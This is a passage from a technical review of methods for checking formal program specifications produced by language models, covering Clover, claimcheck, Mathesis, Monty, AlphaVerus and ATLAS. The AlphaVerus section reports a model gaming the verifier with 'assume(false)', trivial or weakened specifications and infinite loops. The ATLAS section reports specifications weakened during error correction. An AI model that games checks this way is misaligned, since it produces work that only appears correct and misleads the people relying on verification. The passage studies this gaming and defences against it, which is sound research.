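  ensures yes ==> exists r :: 0 <= r <= n && r * r == n
  ensures !yes ==> forall r :: 0 < r * r < n ==> r * r != n
```

The last line is meant to rule out an answer of `false` when `n` is a square. But it covers only numbers whose square is less than `n`, and those squares cannot equal `n`. The condition is therefore always true, so a method that returned `false` for every input would satisfy the whole specification.

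The remaining program should report whether one list occurs within another. Its postcondition does not include the result variable and has the form `true <== P`, meaning that `P` implies `true`, which holds whatever `P` is. The code as printed sets the result to `false` just before it ends, so the method is wrong whenever the first list does occur within the second, and its specification allows this.

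These faults are valuable evidence because they arose in ordinary work, and people had presumably looked at the programs before publishing them. But there are only six, and rejecting all six is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false acceptance rate as high as 39%.

Sun and colleagues also rewrote 41 of their correct programs for Verus. Because the Verus specification format was new, they put a few examples of its syntax into each prompt. Clover accepted 32 with one run (78%) and 36 with ten (88%), about the same as for Dafny. All 41 passed doc2code with one run, compared with 49 of 60 in Dafny. Doc2anno again caused most of the rejections. The Verus study included no altered programs, so it didn't measure false acceptances.

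With CodeLlama-34b, a weaker open model, Clover accepted two of the 60 correct Dafny programs, too few for the procedure to be useful. Two programs passed doc2anno, two passed doc2code and six passed anno-complete, while 48 passed anno2doc, which does not require the model to write Dafny. With a model this weak, a rejection mostly reflects the model's inability to write Dafny.

### When GPT-4 wrote the programs as well

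In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 generate whole programs from natural language and used Clover to filter them. This is closer to Clover's intended use, because any faults came from the model. They generated 20 candidates for each of the 60 tasks, or 1,200 in all. Clover accepted 490 of the 548 correct programs (89%) and none of the 652 incorrect ones.

Clover accepted at least one correct program for 39 tasks. For two more, GPT-4 wrote a correct candidate but Clover rejected it. The other 19 tasks, including both sorting tasks, had no correct program among their 20 candidates, so no filter could have found one.

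The 652 rejections may not be much stronger evidence than the 240 altered programs. A wrong candidate tests the reconstruction checks only if Dafny would have verified it, because Dafny alone rejects any candidate whose code does not compile or whose proof fails. Sun and colleagues report the total number of wrong candidates for each task but not how many Dafny alone would have rejected.

Many of the 652 wrong candidates may have failed verification. Of these, 380 come from the 19 tasks without a correct candidate, which include programs that need elaborate loop invariants, and GPT-4 often got those invariants wrong. Its most common problem with Dafny was syntax. If 600 of the wrong candidates had failed verification, only 52 would have tested the added checks, and if all had failed, none would have. So the result shows that the whole filter worked on these tasks, but not how often the five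 reconstruction checks accept a weak specification that verifies.

### What zero in 60 supports

Zero false acceptances in a sample does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a check accepts faulty programs at a rate α and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no acceptance in *n* trials is (1 − α)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of α at which this chance falls to 5%:

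α = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Clover accepted none of the 60 programs in one class, which gives a 95% upper bound of 4.9% on its acceptance rate for such programs. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 5%. Clover could therefore accept one in 20 programs of this kind and still have about a 5% chance of accepting none of the 60.

Using all 240 altered programs would lower the bound to 1.2%, but they are not 240 independent trials. Each original program supplies four of them, which share a signature, test inputs and at least one artifact. If GPT-4 is good at a task, it is likely to reconstruct all four versions well. Clover will reject all four if GPT-4 cannot write the necessary Dafny, for reasons unrelated to the alteration. The classes also test different faults. A user worried about a weak specification paired with a sound docstring learns most from C2 and little from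 C1, where the specification is correct.

Even 60 overstates the number of independent trials, because some CloverBench programs are similar to each other. Four are named `triple` or a numbered variant of it, five swap values and three are linear searches. Clover also rejected eight of the correct programs with ten runs, so rejecting their altered versions is poor evidence that it can tell correct programs from altered ones. Leaving out those eight gives 52 trials and an upper bound of 5.6% on the rate at which Clover accepts altered programs. Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct programs, which gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 93% for that acceptance rate.

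The formula from the first section uses these rates to calculate the share of accepted programs that have weak specifications, which is the figure that matters to a user. If 38% of incoming programs have weak specifications and Clover accepts 87% of the correct ones, a false acceptance rate of 4.9% would make that share about 3%. That would be a large improvement on 38%, but only for programs and faults like those in CloverBench.

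The real rate could be lower than on CloverBench because, as Sun and colleagues point out, they admitted only altered programs that pass Dafny, which makes the set harder than a natural mixture of faulty programs. It could also be higher, because people chose the alterations, so GPT-4 was not especially likely to repeat them, and some alterations left the specification almost empty. The tasks are also of textbook difficulty, and although Sun and colleagues wrote the programs themselves, they acknowledge that GPT-4 had probably seen similar ones in training. Familiarity would help it supply the full specification from the docstring, as doc2anno requires. The statistical bound accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for these differences.

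### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of all six checks with a newer model, but related work suggests that the checks would reject fewer correct programs with current models. Invalid syntax was the main cause of Clover's false rejections, and *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025) reports a large rise in syntactically correct Dafny when its prototype, which generates code by way of Dafny, moved from Claude 3.0 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DafnyPro* (2026), a system that helps language models complete Dafny proofs, used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and verified 94% to 100% of the programs in each of three sets, including CloverBench. However, these rates measure proof success, and a proof can also succeed when the specification is weak.

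How a more capable model would affect false acceptances is harder to predict. It should be better at writing a complete specification from a sound docstring, which would help doc2anno catch faults like those in C2. But it might also be better at guessing the intent behind a weak specification, and anno-complete would then pass more weak specifications than the 44 it passed with GPT-4. Some rejections in C3 may have come from GPT-4's mistakes, and a model that made fewer mistakes would produce fewer of those rejections.

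## Asking a language model whether a specification matches its requirement

The simplest way to check a specification against its requirement is to ask a language model, called a *direct judge*, to read both and decide whether they agree.

The alternative is a *two-step check*, which resembles Clover's anno2doc check. One model translates the specification back into English, and a judge then compares this back-translation with the requirement, so the judge reads only English. Amster and colleagues tested their tool claimcheck, which works this way, against direct judges.

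### The argument for a blind first reading

People who already know what a specification should say tend to read that meaning into it. Amster and colleagues argue that the same is true of models. A model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to see a sorting specification, so it may mistake a postcondition about increasing order for a complete description of sorting. Telling the model to ignore the requirement may not work. If the model never receives the requirement, it can base its back-translation only on the specification.

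Research on model judges gives this some support. Amster and colleagues cite studies in which the order of the candidates and an earlier score shown beside the material both affected a judge's verdict, even when the score carried no information.

Blindness also depends on what else the first model receives. claimcheck removes the method body, which could reveal the intent, but unlike Clover it keeps descriptive method names. An early version of the experiment had a worse leak from row names such as `abs__C1`, which record how the researchers had altered the program. Both claimcheck prompts included these names, while the direct judge's prompt did not. Amster and colleagues discarded those results and reran the tests.

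### The remove_front example

The altered `remove_front` program from CloverBench shows how the two steps work. In slightly rearranged form, its requirement and specification are:

```
// Remove the front element of a and return the result as c.
method remove_front(a: array<int>) returns (c: array<int>)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures c[..] == a[0..a.Length - 1]
```

A Dafny slice includes its lower bound and excludes its upper bound, so the postcondition requires every element except the last. For the array [4, 7, 9], it requires [4, 7] instead of the [7, 9] the user wants. The correct slice is `a[1..]`. Dafny verifies the altered program because its body also removes the last element.

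The specification looks plausible beside the requirement because it has a sensible precondition and its result is one element shorter than the input. In the first step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that `c` contains the elements from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`, meaning all elements except the last. In the second step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared this description with the requirement and disputed the match, because the requirement was to remove the first element, not the last.

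The added explanation mattered because `a.Length - 1` is the index of the last element, so "from index 0 to `a.Length - 1`" could also describe the whole array. A back-translation can be ambiguous or wrong, and a judge that is given only the back-translation cannot check it against the specification.

### A benchmark with harmless rewrites

Amster and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,234 rows. Each row pairs a requirement with a formal text and is labeled "confirmed" if the two match or "disputed" if they don't. The 362 Dafny rows come from CloverBench. The rest come from PutnamBench, a collection of competition mathematics problems stated in proof assistants, which are systems for writing theorems and checking their proofs by machine. Of these, 1,296 are in Lean 4, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq.

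The usual way to get mismatched pairs is to introduce errors into correct ones. A judge could then score well by noticing which texts look edited, without understanding any of them. To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also rewrote correct specifications without changing their meaning and kept the label "confirmed". One rewrite, for a method that swaps two integers, joins two `ensures` clauses with `&&`, which Dafny treats the same as two separate clauses. These rewrites make up 1,029 of the 1,854 confirmed rows.

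The researchers had to show that each rewrite was harmless. In Dafny, they kept a rewrite only if the verifier proved it equivalent to the original under its preconditions and could not prove the postcondition false. In Lean, they required a proof of equivalence for every row. For Isabelle and Rocq, they used five rules that are valid for any statement, such as replacing *P* with "true and *P*".

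The disputed labels have weaker support. The Dafny labels rely on Clover's classes C1, C2 and C6. The researchers left out C3, in which the docstring and specification are both weakened, because the two often still match. For the mathematics, they negated statements, replaced "for all" with "there exists", changed numbers or altered inequalities, and labelled each result according to the rule they had used. They acknowledge that changing a number or inequality occasionally leaves the meaning intact.

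### What the two-step check gained

Amster and colleagues score each method by *macro recall*, the average of two rates. One is the share of confirmed rows that the method accepts (*confirmed recall*), and the other is the share of disputed rows that it disputes (*disputed recall*). With α for the rate of false acceptance and β for the rate of false rejection, both as fractions,

macro recall = ((1 − β) + (1 − α)) / 2.

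A judge that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, whatever the mix of rows.

A direct judge might do worse only because it has less guidance. The researchers therefore tested it with just a yes-or-no question and again with the guidance that claimcheck's judge receives, which lists harmless rewrites and kinds of mismatch to look for. They also tested a version of claimcheck whose judge sees the specification as well as the back-translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every test.

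| Method (macro recall, %) | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Direct judge with list | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees specification | 91.7 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| claimcheck | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

The list alone accounts for more than half of the Dafny improvement, 4.9 of the 9.1 points. The remaining 4.2 points come from few rows, as claimcheck corrected 24 of the informed direct judge's errors and made nine new ones. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time if the methods were equally good.

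Most of the gain comes from fewer false rejections. Across the four languages, confirmed recall ranged from 66.5% to 85.6% for the informed direct judge and from 77.8% to 91.7% for claimcheck. It rose on both the untouched originals and the rewrites. Disputed recall rose only on Dafny, from 92.3% to 94.5%, and fell on Lean from 95.9% to 88.4%.

This matters a lot to someone filtering specifications. The table below converts the recall figures for Dafny and Lean into error rates. The last column applies the formula from the first section, again assuming that 38% of the incoming specifications are bad.

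| Language and method | False acceptance | False rejection | Bad share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, direct judge with list | 7.7% | 14.4% | 5.2% |
| Dafny, claimcheck | 5.5% | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| Lean, direct judge with list | 4.1% | 29.5% | 3.4% |
| Lean, claimcheck | 11.6% | 12.6% | 7.5% |

On Dafny, claimcheck is better in every column. On Lean, it has higher macro recall, but the share of bad specifications among those it accepts would be more than twice as large.

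These results only partly support the argument for blindness. The direct judge, which knew the requirement, made more false rejections than false acceptances, and the two-step check mainly reduced the false rejections. If knowing the requirement biased judges toward agreement, a blind reading should mainly reduce false acceptances. One likely reason the two-step check reduced false rejections is that plain English hides formal details that do not affect the meaning. When Amster and colleagues gave claimcheck's judge the specification as well, it disputed more of the faithful rows, and confirmed recall fell by 2.8 points on Dafny and by 9.9 to 12.0 points on the other languages.

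### Removing one part at a time

A more direct test of blindness is to let the first model see the requirement. Macro recall then fell by at least 0.8 points on every language, including a drop from 93.1% to 90.1% on Dafny. Disputed recall dropped by 6.0 to 8.8 points, while confirmed recall held steady or rose. These results fit the argument that a back-translation written with the requirement in view tends to echo the requirement, so the judge misses the mismatch.

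Amster and colleagues also removed the back-translation and had the judge compare the requirement with the specification directly, keeping its usual prompt and output form. Dafny macro recall was 86.7%, below the 88.9% for the simple direct judge with the list and the 91.7% for the version whose judge sees both the specification and the back-translation. Claimcheck's more elaborate output form therefore does not explain its advantage.

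The prompts might also give away the benchmark's answers. claimcheck prompts the first model to ignore meaningless structure, such as a double negation, and many of the benchmark's harmless rewrites add such structure. When the researchers removed some of the relevant rules from the lists, macro recall changed by at most 0.8 points. The lists therefore probably don't give away the answers, although the gain might still be smaller on a benchmark with fewer trivial rewrites.

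The benchmark is also easy in other ways. Negated statements make up 92% of the disputed rows in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a negation is easier to notice than a missing condition. All the texts are short. The Dafny rows are the most relevant to weak specifications, but only 60 of them are C2 programs, in which the specification alone is at fault.

### A better judge leaves less to gain

Amster and colleagues repeated the test with other judges, keeping Claude Haiku 4.5 for the back-translations. They did this only for the version whose judge also sees the specification, so the tool might score higher than the claimcheck columns below show.

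| Judge (macro recall, %) | Dafny, direct | Dafny, direct with list | Dafny, claimcheck | Lean, direct | Lean, direct with list | Lean, claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 79.7 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 54.7 | 55.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.0 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 63.4 | 72.8 | 82.0 |

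Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest judge, and with it claimcheck and the informed direct judge scored within a point of each other on every language. Claimcheck raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 27 points on Lean, where the model had done little better as a direct judge than always giving the same answer. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off because the required output format was not available with reasoning on, so its scores may understate its ability.

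Gemini 3.7 Flash with one call and the list also beat the full two-step check with Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 95.6% to 93.1% on Dafny. Changing the judge raised the score more than adding the blind reading did. Nobody has published a score for the fully blind version with Gemini, so that version may still help slightly.

### Mathesis, where the direct judge won

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, found the opposite. They took proof problems from China's university entrance examination and Lean statements of those problems, including some faulty statements written by models. They then compared the verdicts of three checks with human labels, using DeepSeek-V3 for every model role.

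| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation and comparison | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of accepted statements that were faithful, and recall is the share of faithful statements that the check accepted. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The paper's discussion is slightly confusing because it attributes the back-translation check's low recall to missed inconsistencies, which would lower precision under these definitions. Elsewhere it uses "false positives" for unfaithful statements that the check accepted, which fits the definitions.

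On this reading, the direct judge accepted every faithful statement, but 27% of the statements it accepted were unfaithful. The back-translation check accepted few unfaithful statements but rejected half of the faithful ones.

F1 ignores correct rejections, so it favours a lenient judge when most statements are faithful. Yu and colleagues do not report what share of their statements were faithful. If it was 73%, a judge that accepted every statement would have the same F1 as the direct judge. Its macro recall would be 50%, compared with about 70% for the back-translation check. The published precision and recall imply that the back-translation check would have higher macro recall than the direct judge if more than about 60% of the statements were faithful, and lower otherwise.

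The choice of metric cannot explain everything, since a check that rejects half of all faithful statements is of limited use. The experiments also differed in several other ways. The direct judge in *Mathesis* was told to break the problem into components, match them and explain its reasoning, while the direct judge of Amster and colleagues gave only a yes or no. The claimcheck judge had a list of harmless differences, meant to prevent the kind of false rejection that hurt the back-translation check in *Mathesis*. The faulty statements in *Mathesis* came from models, while those in the claimcheck benchmark came from deliberate edits. DeepSeek-V3 is also an older model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

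LeanScorer, a more structured direct judge, beat both. One model call lists the conditions and conclusions of the problem without seeing the Lean statement. Another call compares each item with the Lean statement and rates it as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major one. A single major inconsistency sets the score to zero, several minor ones lower it, and the check accepts statements that score above 0.6. *FormalRx* (2026) re-implemented the method and reports comparable performance.

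The decomposition gives the judge a list to check the statement against, which should make a missing condition easier to notice. But Yu and colleagues found that LeanScorer occasionally passed statements whose conclusion was `True`, because the statements contained all the right conditions.

### Formalizing the back-translation again

The direct judge and the two-step check both rely on a model for the final judgment. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces that judgment with a logical test. A model formalizes a rule, translates the result back into English without seeing the original rule, and formalizes the English again. A solver, Z3, then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. The test works only if both versions use the same vocabulary, so the researchers prepared a fixed set of predicates for each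 subject.

They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Between 44.7% and 67.1% of the rules passed at first, depending on the model and area of law. When a rule failed, a model diagnosed which of the three translations had gone wrong, and the system redid that translation and those after it. When each model diagnosed its own failures, the pass rate rose to between 78.9% and 85.7%.

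The final comparison does not use the original rule. Suppose a model formalizes a request to sort a list as "the output is in increasing order". An accurate back-translation gives the same condition in English, and an accurate second formalization reproduces the first. Because these later steps were accurate, the solver finds the two formalizations equivalent and the weak specification passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Clover's doc2anno check avoids it when the docstring is sound, because the check rebuilds the specification from the docstring.

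Their own figures suggest that the solver's test does little to detect weakened rules. They separately had a small language-inference model compare each original rule with its back-translation. Among rules that passed the solver's test, the model classed 10.7% of back-translations as weaker than the original, compared with 9.7% among rules that failed. Contradictions and unrelated texts were more common among the failures, at 28.7% compared with 16.2%. However, the inference model is unreliable on legal text.

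One of the researchers also judged 25 formalizations without seeing the solver's verdicts. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, and so were eight of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor flaws, so the sample cannot show how the test handles serious ones. The higher pass rate after repair also calls for caution, because more than half of Claude's diagnoses placed the error in the second formalization, and redoing that step does not change the first formalization, which is the one a user would keep.

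### Comparing clause by clause

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) still relies on a model's judgement but makes that judgement more detailed. Its system, Monty, writes formal assertions for Java methods. A model translates each candidate back into natural language, and a judge checks whether every clause of the original has a counterpart in the translation, and vice versa. The judge also receives the method's documentation and parameters. It gives a score from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (full match). Monty averages eight scores and rejects candidates whose average is below 0.6.

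Their example is a method that inserts an element into a list. The requirement is that, if the index is valid, the inserted element ends up at that index. One candidate covered only indexes smaller than the list's old length, omitting insertion at the end. The judge detected the omission and gave the candidate an average of 0.525, so Monty rejected it. Another candidate compared the elements in a way that crashes when the inserted element is null. It was translated back into English as the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which left out the fault, and the judge gave it a perfect 1.0. Only automatically generated tests exposed the fault.

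Liu and colleagues compared scoring methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. A direct judge reached 0.622, a simple back-translation check 0.610, and the clause-by-clause method 0.659, which fell to 0.618 without the documentation and other context. The differences are small, and none of the methods separated correct candidates from wrong ones well.

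The threshold of 0.6 is also lenient. On the largest dataset, with GPT-oss as the model, Monty's filter kept 99.2% of the correct candidates, but only 88.1% of the candidates it kept were correct. The model's first candidate was correct 85.3% of the time. If that rate held for all candidates, the filter accepted roughly three quarters of the wrong ones. The prompt may be partly responsible because it includes an instruction to ignore fine-grained details, and a weak specification may differ from a correct one only in such a detail.

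Monty as a whole does better than its filter alone because it also generates several candidate assertions and tests them against the code. With Qwen2.5-Coder on handwritten requirements, 85.2% of the assertions Monty returned were correct, compared with 64.1% of the model's first attempts.

### Choosing a method

With a strong judge, a single call that includes a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches is the sensible default. It uses half as many calls as the two-step check and did about as well with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The blind back-translation is worth the extra call when the judge is weaker. The model that writes the back-translations can be small, since replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 3.7 Flash for that step changed macro recall by at most 1.1 points. The tool that Amster and colleagues distribute uses different models for the two steps by default.

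The choice of method can depend on which kind of error does more harm. If a rejection leads to expensive human review or many retries, the two-step check has the better record with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a false acceptance would be much worse, the Lean results favour the informed direct judge, despite its lower macro recall. Another option is to accept a specification only when both methods accept it. On the Lean rows, this would have kept false acceptances at or below 4.1%, but it would also have rejected at least 29.5% of the faithful statements.

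Neither method replaces tests where tests are possible. Amster and colleagues cite Verus-SpecGym, in which a model judge missed a quarter of the specification failures that an executable evaluator caught. Before relying on any judge, a user should try it on specifications from the intended project, including deliberately weakened ones and harmless rewrites, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

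If two plausible specifications remain, a person can often choose between them faster than another model call could. Monty looks for an input on which the two differ, such as inserting a null element, and asks the user whether the result is what they intended, which the user can answer without reading either specification.

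## Filtering trivial specifications in a self-improving pipeline

A wrong verdict from the judges in the previous section affects only the specification being judged. In a pipeline that reuses its own output as examples, one can affect everything the model writes afterwards. AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in December 2024 and presented at the ICML conference in 2025, is such a pipeline. Its filter consists of three critics.

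### How AlphaVerus reuses its output

AlphaVerus makes up for the shortage of Verus code by translating verified Dafny programs from DafnyBench, a public collection of 782 programs. Aggarwal and colleagues excluded those that verify without any proof hints, which left 562. Each program already has a specification, so the model only has to carry it over to Verus, and is prompted to leave the specification unchanged.

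Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, does all the writing. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes 256 candidate translations of every source program. Its prompt contains a guide to Verus syntax and some examples, five of them from the Verus repository in the first round.
2. If no candidate for a program verifies, those with valid syntax go into a tree search, where the model rewrites them with the help of the verifier's error messages.
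3. The critics examine the translations that verify. One rejection is enough to discard a translation.
4. The survivors join the pool of examples for the next round.

In the tree search, each node is a whole program together with its errors. Programs with higher scores get more of the rewrites at the next level, and the search goes up to eight levels deep. The score is

s = (v − 0.1e − 0.03w) / (v + u),

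where v and u are the numbers of verified and unverified functions, e is the number of errors and w the number of warnings. A program with two verified functions, one unverified function and one error scores 0.63.

The score depends only on the verifier's output, so deleting a postcondition that Verus cannot prove will raise the score. The repair prompt forbids changes to the specification, except for limits on the size of inputs when Verus reports a possible overflow. Aggarwal and colleagues describe no mechanical check that the model obeys, so the critics have to catch any violations.

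The pipeline never changes the model's weights, so the model improves from round to round only through better examples in its prompts, and bad examples spread the same way. Suppose that one translation in the pool contains the statement `assume(false)`, which tells Verus to take a falsehood as true. Anything follows from a falsehood, so Verus accepts whatever comes after the statement. According to the paper's appendix, each prompt uses a random half of the pool, so about half of the prompts in the next round will contain the trick. If a genuine translation of some hard program verifies once in 256 samples, and the model copies the trick in 5% of samples, about 13 fake translations will verify for every genuine one. The trick also works on programs that the model cannot genuinely translate. In the published algorithm the pool only grows, so a bad translation that gets past the critics stays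 in it even if the critics improve later.

### String rules for fake proofs

The first critic is a list of hand-written rules that search the program's text for `assume(false)`, trivial preconditions, and the marker `#[verifier::external]`, which makes Verus skip a function. Aggarwal and colleagues consider string matching sufficient because Verus has few features of this kind.

A program that contains `assume(false)` may have a good specification and a fake proof, so a critic that examines only the specification has no reason to reject it. The string rules can catch such programs with little computation, but only if someone has listed the pattern. A rule that searches for the exact text `assume(false)` would miss `assume(0 == 1)`, which has the same effect. The preconditions `n > 5` and `n < 3` contain no suspicious text for a string rule to match, although no input satisfies both.

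### A vote on whether the translation matches its source

The second critic is a direct judge that receives the Dafny program and its Verus translation. Its task is easier than that of the judges in the previous section because it compares two formal specifications, using the Dafny one as the reference. It is prompted to restate the preconditions and postconditions of each program, compare them step by step, and answer whether they are the same.

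The prompt also tells the judge to ignore minor differences, including new limits on input size that prevent overflow. Some limits are unavoidable because Dafny's integers are unbounded, while ordinary Rust integers have a fixed number of bits. In the prompt's Fibonacci example, a precondition of n ≤ 47 is reasonable because the next Fibonacci number does not fit in 32 bits, but n ≤ 5 is unreasonable.

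Aggarwal and colleagues sample this judge 32 times and reject the translation if at least *r* of the answers are rejections. They do not give the value of *r*, although it strongly affects the results. Suppose that the judge rejects a faulty translation 10% of the time and a faithful one 5% of the time, and that the samples are independent. With *r* = 1, the vote would reject the faulty translation 97% of the time, but it would also reject the faithful one 81% of the time. With *r* = 17, a simple majority, it would accept both almost every time. Majority voting removes random errors, but it cannot catch an omission that the judge misses in most samples.

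One of the example translations in the paper shows that the vote can fail. The Dafny source defines a function R by

- R(0) = 0
- R(n) = R(n − 1) − n if R(n − 1) > n, and R(n − 1) + n otherwise,

and its postcondition requires the result to equal R(n). The Verus translation instead requires the result to equal n(n + 1)/2. The two agree for n = 1, 2 and 3, where both give 1, 3 and 6. For n = 4, R(4) is 2 and the formula gives 10. Aggarwal and colleagues present this translation as an example immediately after reporting how many translations the critics had accepted, so it had apparently passed all three. The string rules had nothing to find, and the new specification is not weak in the sense of allowing trivial programs, because it permits exactly one result for each input. It belongs to a different function. The comparison model was the critic that should have rejected it.

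This critic also depends on the source being right, since an exact translation of a weak specification is just as weak.

### Attacking the specification with a trivial program

The third critic, the *exploit model*, tries to satisfy the specification without solving the intended task. It receives only the translated specification and is prompted to write a trivial body that verifies, usually one to five lines long and often returning a constant. If Verus accepts any of its 32 attempts, AlphaVerus discards the translation.

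The case that Aggarwal and colleagues describe is a specification for an array task that leaves out the length of the result. In the following Verus function, written here as an illustration, the requirement is to return an array with every element doubled:

```
fn double_all(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: Vec<i32>)
    requires
        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < a.len() ==> -1000 <= a[i] <= 1000,
    ensures
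        forall|i: int| 0 <= i < r.len() ==> r[i] == 2 * a[i],
{
    Vec::new()
}
```

The precondition keeps the doubled values within range. The postcondition is vacuously true of an empty array, just as the empty list counted as sorted, so Verus accepts the body. The exploit model needs to find only this one line. If the specification also required `r.len() == a.len()`, an empty array would fail for any non-empty input, and a body would have to produce the right number of elements, each with the right value.

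A successful exploit is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion, because the verifier has proved that the trivial program meets the specification. AlphaVerus stores each specification with its exploit and shows the exploit model a random selection of these pairs in later rounds, so that the model can reuse old tricks on new specifications. One example in the exploit model's prompt is a function for powers of two with the postcondition `result == result`, which is true of any value.

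An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If an exploit exists and each attempt has a 5% chance of finding it, 32 independent attempts have an 81% chance of finding it. That falls to 28% if each attempt has a 1% chance. The pipeline also retries every source program in every round, which gives weak translations more chances to pass the filter.

More attempts will not help if no trivial program satisfies the specification. Another of the paper's example translations specifies a function that searches part of an array for a value `x` and returns the *last* position of `x`, or −1 if `x` does not occur there. If the translation had dropped the clause that rules out later occurrences, the specification would be weak, because a program that returned the first position would satisfy it. But always returning −1 would fail whenever `x` is present, and always returning any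 other constant would fail whenever `x` is not at that position. Even the weakened specification requires a real search, so an attack limited to trivial programs would miss the fault. Only the comparison model could catch it, and model judges tend to overlook omissions like this one.

The exploit model can also reject correct specifications, because the right program for some tasks is trivial. In CloverBench, for example, `return_seven` should return 7, which takes one line. The published rule discards a translation whenever a simple solution verifies, without checking whether that solution is the intended one. A pipeline that collects examples loses little by discarding some easy programs, but such rejections would be a nuisance in a tool that checks specifications for users.

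### What happened without the critics

Aggarwal and colleagues ran the self-improvement process without the critics on 100 DafnyBench programs. Many translations appeared to succeed, mainly because the model had learned to write `assume(false)`. At first one translation used it, and soon all of them did, while the number of correct translations levelled off.

Even after the ban on that statement, the model wrote trivial specifications, left small gaps in translated ones, and used rarer debugging features, such as one that permits infinite loops. Infinite loops help the model cheat because a function that never returns violates no postcondition.

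The experiment shows that some filter is necessary. It provides less evidence about the two language-model critics, because `assume(false)` caused most of the damage and a string rule is enough to stop it. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the subtler failures but do not count them, and they did not remove the critics one at a time. The separate contributions of the comparison and exploit models are therefore unknown.

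With all three critics in place, AlphaVerus translated about 45% of the 562 programs. The collection contains 247 translated programs, 102 records of successful repairs and 579 exploit pairs. The number of exploit pairs is striking because the model was given a specification and told not to change it. However, this number can't be read as a rate of weak specifications, because several pairs may come from attempts at the same source program, and some may reflect a source specification that was already weak or a task whose correct solution is trivial.

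Aggarwal and colleagues report no error rates for the critics. They could have estimated false acceptances by reading a sample of the 247 remaining translations, and false rejections by reading a sample of the discarded ones. The R(n) example shows that false acceptances occur, but one case is not enough to estimate their rate.

Examples from the collection helped models solve more of a set of 85 Verus functions derived from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. GPT-4o solved 27.1% with ordinary examples and 37.7% with examples from the collection, and smaller models improved too. But people had written the specifications in that test, and the models supplied only the code and proofs. A translation with a slightly weak specification can still teach a model how to write a loop invariant, so the gain does not show that the specifications in the collection are correct.

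### Testing specifications with known answers

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025), a later pipeline, has a better reference to check against because it starts from programming contest problems that come with a description, a working Python solution and test cases. A model first writes a Dafny specification for each problem, then writes the code and proof in a separate stage.

They found that the specifications were often too weak, especially in their postconditions, and that successive rounds of error correction weakened them further. AlphaVerus's search score creates the same incentive to weaken specifications. ATLAS addresses this problem in two ways.

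The first is to freeze the specification before the second stage. The model may rewrite it while working on the proof, but every function, predicate and method must keep its preconditions unchanged and can gain postconditions but not lose any. The pipeline enforces this rule, whereas AlphaVerus gives an instruction in a prompt. As described, though, the rule covers only preconditions and postconditions, not the bodies of helper predicates, which can hold part of a specification's meaning.

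The second is to test each specification on known inputs and outputs, using small lemmas for Dafny to prove. For a sorting problem with the input [3, 1] and the correct output [1, 3], one of these lemmas might be:

```
lemma Perturbation(s: seq<int>, r: seq<int>)
  requires s == [3, 1]
  requires r == [3, 1]   // wrong: should be [1, 3]
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{ }
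```

The lemma fixes a wrong output and asks whether it satisfies the postcondition. If Dafny proves the lemma, the specification accepts a wrong answer. ATLAS uses three kinds of lemma:

| Lemma | What Dafny tries to prove | If the proof succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | the correct output satisfies the postconditions | the specification allows the right answer | it forbids the right answer, or the proof is too hard |
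| Contradiction | no other output satisfies them | the specification determines the answer for this input | it allows another answer, or the proof is too hard |
| Perturbation | a particular wrong output satisfies them | the specification is weak | it forbids this wrong answer, or the proof is too hard |

Contradiction lemmas would be the best test of strength, but Bakšys and colleagues report that Dafny often cannot prove them unaided. Perturbation lemmas are easier to prove, but the result depends on which wrong outputs the model tries. The paper's examples include flipped truth values, integers off by some amount, and swapped sequence elements. In the sorting example, the swapped output [3, 1] is not in increasing order, so the lemma fails and the weak specification looks sound. The outputs [] and [1, 1] would have revealed the weakness.

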